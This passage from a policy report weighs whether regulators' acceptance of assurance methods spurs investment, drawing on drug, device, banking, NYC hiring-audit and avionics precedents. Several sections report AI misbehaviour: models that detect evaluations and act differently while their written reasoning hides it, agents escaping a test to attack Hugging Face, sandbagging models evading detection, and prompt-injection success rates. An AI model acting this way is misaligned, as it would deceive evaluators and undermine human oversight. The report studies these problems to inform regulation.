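| About £1 billion and 12,500 jobs, 2024 | Britain's AI assurance industry | Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance |
| £11 million | UK fund for new assurance methods | Public money, so no guide to what firms would risk |
| £15 million at launch, 2025 | The UK institute's Alignment Project | Also pays for research on making models safe |
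| Just over $10 million, 2023 | A safety research fund from four developers and several donors | Does not show how much the developers gave |
| $7.5 million | Donations to the auditing institute AVERI | Supports one organisation, including its policy work |

The last four rows add up to roughly $50 million, enough to fund about five of the $10 million audit programmes in the worked example. The first row is much larger but provides almost no evidence about frontier models, because it includes firms that check ordinary business software and measures sales of assurance rather than spending to develop it.

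Promises are an even weaker guide than grants. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team never received that share.

### Why developers paid

Much of this work is useful to developers whether or not regulators accept it. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that traditional tests cover too few situations, resemble ordinary use poorly, and can reveal to a model that it is being tested, so a company may learn about a fault only after release. The paper's method removes identifying details from real conversations with a recent model and has the new model continue them. One bad release could easily cost a company with hundreds of millions of users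 more than $8.2 million, the value at which the developer in the worked example should stop waiting for official criteria.

Reputation is a second motive. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model by its own measures. Its June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, makes a favourable comparison with other developers' models. A company needs tests to support such claims. But concern for reputation favours work that people can see. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Customers can notice a watermark but not poor server security, though securing servers may also be harder.

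The prospect of regulation probably helped the policies spread. Most of them appeared in 2025, the year of the EU Code and SB 53, and Anthropic tested its June 2026 models under both its own policy and the compliance framework it wrote for California's law. However, 16 companies had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies by February 2025, and that deadline fits the timing at least as well. Anthropic's first policy dates from 2023, before either the EU Code or SB 53 existed. Law and political pressure therefore better explain why other companies followed than why the first one started.

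The hope that a regulator will accept a particular method is the most relevant motive here, but it has the least evidence. The spending fits the theory of the option to wait fairly well. Tests and interpretability tools, which help a developer's own engineers, grew quickly, while safety cases, which exist largely to persuade others, spread unevenly. But weak demand would produce the same pattern, and nobody with the power to stop a release was demanding safety cases.

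Safety cases are also harder to write for AI than for aircraft, for reasons that clear criteria would not remove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that aircraft engineers start from a precise specification and can trace how each part might fail. AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, often have no agreed right answer to test it against, and may change it a few weeks later. An organisation that builds on somebody else's model may not learn of the change.

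### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The city specified the main calculation, the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Auditors must report such ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests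 discrimination.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two employers with identical software can reach opposite conclusions.

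A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because they might not use such a tool or might have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

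The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue the employer, so a lawyer might reasonably consider the city's fine a smaller risk.

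The fine is up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a full year. An employer that cares only about the fine should buy a $20,000 audit if it sees more than about a 4% chance of paying that full-year maximum. Employers had little reason to think the chance was that high, because the city relied on complaints for enforcement, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller confirmed that enforcement was weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's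 recommendations, so compliance may improve. DLA Piper is a law firm and would gain if employers worried more about enforcement, but the counts are the Comptroller's.

The law created some business for auditors. By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 published audits, though only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. They judged the audits inadequate as tests of bias, partly because many lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Many tools that appeared to meet the 0.8 threshold could have been below it if applicants with missing data had been counted.

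The law seems to have led at least one firm to invest in the calculation it prescribes. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their company, Eticas, cut its existing, broader method for auditing bias down to the law's requirements and built software to automate them. This is sensible for an auditor whose customers need a certificate, and it makes compliance cheaper, but the money went into doing a narrow test faster. The firm used what it had learned to recommend improvements to the law, and did not conclude that the narrow test was good enough.

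Local Law 144 therefore offers some support for both sides of the argument. A clear formula was not enough to make employers publish audits when they could exempt themselves and expected no inspection, which supports the view that demand matters more. But the law's vague definition of a covered tool made enforcement very difficult. A city that fixed only the definition or only the lack of inspections would probably still see few useful audits.

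### Models that recognise a test

The formula in New York at least measures a fairly stable tool, whereas a frontier model may behave differently because someone is testing it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", Fortune reported. In 2026 an evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of another model for this reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

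Volkswagen engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned diesel cars' exhaust only during the test, and investigators could find that software. A model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no line of code for investigators to find.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, shows that a cue can be as small as an email address and a short profile. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who appeared to be asking. They gave Claude models the email addresses and short profiles of 280 people: 70 well-known figures in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical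 dilemmas, estimated whether they could solve hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that were close to harmful.

With well-known AI figures, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and they graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. These average effects are tiny, but the effects were larger for particular people, especially safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points and the models were 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The team then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families and found lower confidence with Askell in 22 of them, with a statistically clear drop in 16.

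The study varied the user's identity rather than comparing tests with real use, and none of the changes was obviously dangerous. Its most worrying result is that the newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, although their behaviour still changed. Some older models mentioned it often, including Claude Opus 4.5, which did so in 30% of cases. A supervisor who reads the reasoning would therefore conclude that the newer models no longer had the problem.

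Developers know about this limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model Beam mentions being tested at similar rates in safety tests and ordinary use, except in one kind of test. The developer adds that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. More reassuringly, *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research in which reasoning models said that they were being tested but behaved much as they would have otherwise.

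All this makes any fixed test hard for a regulator to defend. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but the test may still contain cues that it is a test, such as invented companies and hypothetical names. A model could respond to those cues without having seen the questions. The NSA's classified benchmark has this weakness too. The essay *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also argues that many different models could pass the same test and then behave differently in situations it did not cover.

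A regulator could instead require realistic test conditions, as officials now do by testing cars on the road. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling ordinary use is enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. Another option is to examine the model's internals, though few outsiders have the access this requires. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

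The same problem gives developers a reason to invest even without a regulator, because a company that cannot trust its own tests does not know how its product will behave. Some of the newest assurance work, including OpenAI's simulations, is an attempt to solve that problem.

### Which lessons carry over from drugs, devices and banks

The cancer evidence was the strongest sign that regulatory acceptance shifts research spending, but it is currently the least safe to apply to AI. Drug companies ran more trials where the FDA accepted a faster measure because they could not sell a drug without approval. AI developers can already release models without approval, so official acceptance of an audit of a model's internals would not give them any new permission. The finding would become relevant if governments began requiring approval before release. The device studies have the same limitation because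 they measure how long companies waited for approval.

AI models change quickly, which weakens the case for copying the FDA's qualification programme. Bone density took 12 years to qualify, but bones stayed the same during that time, whereas Anthropic published system cards for at least seven new models or pairs of models between February and September 2026. Its August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that even a month now seemed a long delay. A regulator could still usefully accept a method that works on many generations of models, but it would have to keep checking that the method still worked. In the Transluce study, the effects neither grew nor shrank steadily from one version to the next, so a method validated on last year's model might miss problems in this year's.

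Because there are few AI developers, they could reduce the pioneer disadvantage by sharing the cost of teaching the regulator. If five developers split the worked example's $6 million cost, each would pay $1.2 million and could still expect to gain $3.8 million. Drug companies shared the burden in much this way when they pooled their trials to qualify bone density, and it should be easier to gather five AI companies than 15 drug makers. The AI companies might still prefer to wait for the regulator, and any firm outside the group could copy the result. Having few developers also makes research harder, because nobody will be able to compare a dozen developers, whose dealings with officials are mostly private, the way Stern compared 847 devices.

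The lessons from banks, including the German banks that underreported their risks, apply best to AI developers because banks, like AI developers, supplied most of the evidence about themselves and could use many of their models without permission. However, bank examiners could visit and ask to see the work, a power that AI regulators mostly lack or have barely used.

The rest applies only to the extent that the harm can be measured. Some AI harms are frequent enough to count. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time when allowed ten attempts. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success is about 7%, so a test that allows one attempt would pass the same model about 93% of the time. This is the reverse of the drug regulator's problem with repeated trials, and an AI regulator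 could solve it by specifying the number of attempts. The regulator could also check later whether models that did well in the test had fewer real attacks, as researchers checked whether denser bones meant fewer fractures.

Nobody can run that check on a test for biological weapons or loss of control. For those risks, an AI regulator would be in much the same position as the regulators who gave up on banks' own models of operational risk.

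## Can regulators give certainty without fixing the method?

A fixed test may go out of date and companies can game it, but a broad aim leaves them guessing what will satisfy the regulator. Regulators in medicine, finance and aviation have tried arrangements between the two, promising a company something narrower, such as a ruling on one planned trial.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

A drug company can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment before it starts a large trial. It sends the agency its plan, including which patients it will enrol, what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If the two sides agree, the agency cannot later object to the design unless a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug emerges after the trial has begun.

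That exception hurt the drug company Amarin. It had an agreement for a trial of whether its purified fish oil, Vascepa, lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in people already taking statins. The trial succeeded, but trials of other drugs had meanwhile suggested that lowering triglycerides did not prevent heart attacks, and in October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. Amarin had to wait for a much longer trial of more than 8,000 patients. The results, reported in 2018, showed about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking Vascepa, though critics suspect that the placebo exaggerated the difference. Because the FDA was free to abandon a surrogate it no longer trusted, the company could not fully rely on the agreement.

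In the worked example of the option to wait, the developer would build its internals audits immediately only if it was about 85% sure of acceptance. An agreement that the regulator honours 90% of the time would therefore be enough, but 80% would be too low. Agreeing on the measure and analysis in advance also stops a company from choosing more flattering ones after seeing the results.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers scientific advice, which binds neither side. Regnstrom, Koenig and colleagues (2010) studied 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007. Companies that had asked for advice were no more likely to win approval than companies that had not. But those that followed the advice were much more likely to win approval than companies that had never asked, and those that departed from it were much less likely. The EMA's own analysis of later applications found a similar gap.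 More than four in five succeeded when the agency found the company's plan acceptable or the company changed it as advised, compared with about two in five when the company did not make the advised changes.

These figures probably overstate the value of the advice. A company with a promising drug and plenty of money can afford the larger trial the agency recommends, while one that ignores the recommendation may not have been able to afford it. Large companies also had higher approval rates in general. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without access to advice, and count the drugs they chose to develop as well as those that won approval.

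### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a limited number of real customers under the regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 for financial technology. The authority admits firms in groups, gives each firm individual guidance and can relax some rules during the trial.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compared how firms' funding changed after they entered the sandbox with the funding of other firms over the same period. This was possible because the groups entered at different times. Entry increased the capital that firms raised by 15% and their probability of raising any by 50%. Participants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The evidence suggested that entry helped because investors could learn more about a firm that the regulator had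 examined, and because the firm's regulatory costs fell.

This is some of the best evidence that early contact with a regulator attracts investment. The comparison controls for market-wide swings and lasting differences between firms, but a firm may apply just when it is about to grow, and the regulator chooses which applicants to admit. Some investors may also have treated admission as a sign of quality, which would lose its value if every firm were admitted. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits beyond the participants. If outsiders learn from the firms that go first, a sandbox spreads what those firms learn without leaving them to carry the whole burden of learning it.

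Both studies concern investment in companies and their products, and an AI sandbox might not attract money for assurance methods. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or share one. Each participant receives a final report that regulators must take into account in its favour. A participant that follows the regulators' guidance in good faith also avoids fines. An assurance firm could use a sandbox to show officials how an audit works on a real system.

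Sandboxes do less to prevent gaming, because a company knows it is under observation. They also depend on keeping any harm small. A fintech company can limit the number of customers in a trial and compensate them for losses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so an AI regulator could not assume that a trial would stay contained.

### Plans for future changes

A company that improves a medical device may need new permission from the FDA, which works badly for software because companies update it often. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

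Suppose a program detects tumours in chest scans. Its plan might let the company retrain the program on images from more hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fresh set of scans. If an updated version finds only 88%, the company has to keep the old one or apply again. The scans must be fresh because a company that reused the same ones could gradually fit its program to them.

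Such a plan saves repeated waits and rewards a company for building a good test that it can run on every update. The plan also locks in that test, though only for one product and a stated set of changes. Few results exist yet, so the case for these plans rests mainly on their design. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A frontier developer could use such a plan for small updates to a model, but not for the next generation, because it cannot describe that generation's abilities beforehand.

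### Safe harbours

A safe harbour guarantees acceptance to companies that use a listed method and lets others try to prove that their own method is as good. The EU's harmonised standards work this way. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues explain in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (2026) that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains the same presumption of conformity as the AI Act. A company that builds AI into a machine's safety controls will need approval under both laws from a notified body. But notified bodies have not yet accepted any systematic method for judging such AI, so these companies have little to gain from the safe harbour.

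Even a good safe harbour can discourage alternatives. In the worked example, a developer that spends $10 million on a listed method is sure of acceptance worth $30 million, a net gain of $20 million. An unlisted method with an even chance of acceptance has an expected value of $15 million before costs, so the developer would prefer the listed method even if the unlisted one cost nothing.

The result changes if the regulator lets a company fall back on the listed method when its new one fails. The company is then sure of eventual acceptance. It pays for the new method and has an even chance of also paying 10 for the listed one, so if the new method costs less than 5, the company should try it first. A regulator can therefore reduce lock-in by reviewing unlisted methods early enough for companies to fall back. It cannot easily remove the incentive to do only what the list requires, especially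 if following the list also protects a company from lawsuits.

### Arguing for a safety goal

A regulator can also set a goal, such as reducing risk to a tolerable level, and require each company to argue in a safety case that it has met the goal. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company chooses its methods, so it can use a new one as soon as that method supports a claim in its argument. The regulator can reject a weak step in the argument without rewriting its rules.

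Locherer and colleagues want safety cases to make this kind of review easier. Each claim should be precise enough to measure, and an assessor should be able to examine it separately. The company should keep checking its claims after the product is on sale. For example, if a machine that has to detect people misses someone in five consecutive video frames, that could show that a claim in the safety case is false. The company would have to investigate without waiting for someone to be hurt. Continued checking makes it harder to protect a claim with selective evidence, but it works only for failures that give some warning.

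A company can also write a safety case to persuade. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently led work on a safety case for the fleet. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that people had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The company left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed the work over. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, and suggested the name "risk case" to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion that a system is safe.

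### Proof instead of tests in aircraft software

Aviation regulators have accepted a new assurance method without requiring anyone to use it. Airliner software must satisfy the DO-178 standard, which lists up to 66 objectives for the most critical programs. For decades companies met many of these by testing. Formal proof is an alternative in which engineers write a requirement in mathematical language and use a program to prove that the code meets it. For example, a proof can show that a function will never command a wing flap to move beyond 40 degrees, whatever the input, whereas testing checks only some of the possible inputs.

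The 1992 version, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative but did not say what would make them acceptable. Joyce (2011) writes in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the applicant had to persuade the authority, and that users complained of having "no objective criteria". Airbus won credit for proofs on the A380, apparently with some difficulty. Industry and government experts began revising the standard in March 2005 and published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, in December 2011.

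DO-333 sets out what a company must show about whichever method it uses, rather than listing approved tools. The method must be sound, meaning it "never asserts that a property is true when it may not be true". The company must also show that its mathematical description of the software is conservative, so that anything true of the description is true of the software.

Joyce illustrates this with a power switch that responds to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer leaves y out of the description to simplify it. If the description implies that the power stays off after z until the next x, it is wrong, because y can also turn the power on. A conservative description would have to allow for the power coming on at any time. A proof based on the first description could be mathematically correct and still lead to false conclusions about the aircraft.

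Companies also needed a substitute for test coverage. When engineers test a program, they record which parts of the code ran. Code that never ran may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or something that should not be there. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 requires four other checks. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how Airbus met them:

| What the company has to establish | What Airbus did |
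|---|---|
| The proof fully covers each requirement, and its assumptions hold | Proved each property for all inputs and verified every assumption |
| The requirements specify an output for every input | Used the proof tool to look for gaps, then checked the requirements by hand |
| The code uses data only as the design intended | Compared the flow of data in the code with the design |
| No code lacks a requirement | Proved what the reachable code did, and had an independent reviewer look for unreachable code |

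Airbus used these proofs instead of tests of individual functions for parts of the software in the A380, A350 and A400M. It still tested how the parts worked together on the aircraft's hardware, including their timing. It also checked that the properties it had proved still held after the code was translated into machine instructions. No proof could show that the engineers had thought of every requirement.

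### Who invested in formal proof

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that Airbus began moving proof tools from research into its software teams in 2001 and was using a tool called Caveat by 2002. Dassault Aviation, which makes business jets, began experimenting in 2004. Both companies therefore invested years before the criteria existed. They had good reason to, because checking aircraft software can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of its development. Airbus could save money only if officials let proofs replace tests, so it negotiated acceptance of the proofs case by case.

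At Dassault, setting up a proof took about one person-month, the same as the manual analysis it replaced. The company saved no time on the first release but about a month on each later one. AI developers also release models often, but retraining can change the whole network, so they might have to repeat much of the setup each time.

Airbus expanded its investment after 2011. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a new process for all of Airbus's new avionics software projects. The process aimed to cut the cost of designing and checking individual functions by 75%. The team had not reached that target but was confident of a 50% cut on the first two projects. Half the team worked for Airbus, and no firm measurements existed yet. They also attribute the investment to the growing size and cost of the software, so DO-333 may have made the investment easier without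 being the reason for it.

Acceptance did less for companies without Airbus's experience. NASA expected them to need more guidance, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and the equipment maker Rockwell Collins to prepare it. This produced Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which applies three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system. In the *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), 31 people in American aerospace gave 120 answers about what was preventing wider use of these methods. The most common answer was lack of education, given 27 times. Only four answers were that proofs earned no credit towards certification, and three that officials were reluctant to change. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had formally recognised the new standard only in July 2013, so the survey reflects the early days of acceptance. But *Applying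 a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) still reported that formal methods had not spread much, although several standards allowed them.

DO-333 seems to have avoided locking in a particular tool. Airbus later began replacing Caveat, which had become obsolete, with a newer program, and nobody had to rewrite the supplement. But this neutrality left questions open, and Joyce worried that companies would not know what evidence of soundness would satisfy an official. The supplement also required companies to establish coverage of each software component either by proof or by testing, because its drafters knew of no practical way to combine the two. It removed much of the uncertainty about what an official would ask, but less about which answers the official would accept.

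### Criteria for an internals audit

An AI regulator could similarly state what any method must show before it counts as evidence for a particular claim. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) treats aviation's experience as a hint of how mature formal methods for AI would have to be. Audits of model internals are far from that standard. Nobody can write down everything a frontier model should do, and no current audit is guaranteed to find a hidden ability.

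A regulator could ask for measured error rates instead. One team would train some models to hide an ability and leave others alone, and auditors would try to tell them apart. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published an exercise of this kind, which tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. The auditors could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones, so a regulator that had already required one of those methods would have had to reconsider.

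If an audit misses one hidden ability in ten, its chance of finding all of them in 29 altered models is 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%. Finding all 29 is therefore reasonable evidence that the audit misses fewer than one in ten. The regulator would also need to know how often the audit flags a model that has no hidden ability, since an audit that flagged every model would also find all 29.

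A developer could choose any method that passed, and an assurance firm could plan its research around the target. But auditors who knew how the trial models had learned to hide their abilities might still game the trial by building a tool that found only those cases. The regulator should therefore keep some of the training methods secret and change them often. It would also have to check whether abilities planted in a model are as hard to find as ones that arise by accident. If planted abilities are easier to find, the trial has the same fault as the description of the power switch that left out y.

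### The UK Institute's plan

The British government is starting from best practice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, proposes to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The Institute says it does not want to impose requirements. It has material to build on, including a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. In July, the Institute also reported advice from an international network of similar bodies that evaluators should be clear about which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Knowing this would help a developer decide whether an internals audit was worth buying.

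This sequence resembles the history of DO-333, in which companies tried the method first and experts then wrote the criteria from that experience. This order reduces the risk of locking in a weak test. But DO-333 took almost seven years from the first meeting to publication, and an AI developer that releases a model every six months would release about 13 in that time. The Institute's plan may also encourage developers to wait for the standards. The Institute could reduce this incentive by publishing provisional criteria early, with a review date, and by promising that evidence gathered under them will count for a fixed period.

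The Institute cannot promise this alone, because it has no power to accept or refuse anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it depends on companies' goodwill for access. A body with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could give the Institute's trials more force by agreeing to recognise methods that passed them.

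Staffing would limit any of these arrangements, because advance agreements, sandboxes and safety cases all need officials who can question a company's experts. The Institute has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, but advising every developer and assurance firm individually would be a much larger job. Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that the EU may have too few notified bodies for safety-critical AI. Fees could pay for more reviewers, as they do at the FDA and the EMA, but it will take time to find or train people who understand both AI and regulation. Even a 45-day review like the FDA's would take up about a quarter of a six-month release cycle.

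Private advice also favours companies that already know the regulator. Airbus and Dassault had invested early in formal proof, and both had staff in the group that drafted DO-333. Their experience was valuable, and the chance to shape the criteria gives companies a reason to invest early. But the criteria may then suit the methods those companies already own. The Institute has partnerships with several of the largest AI developers, while a small assurance firm has no model to offer it. The EMA gives small companies a large discount on scientific advice. An AI regulator could do the same, let assurance firms apply without a developer, and publish each decision after a delay long enough to give the first applicant some advantage.

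A regulator could make safety cases less one-sided by paying an independent team to write the case against release and requiring the developer to answer it. The Institute has the expertise to do this now. But a developer that lost the argument could still release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Britain has no power to halt a release, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.
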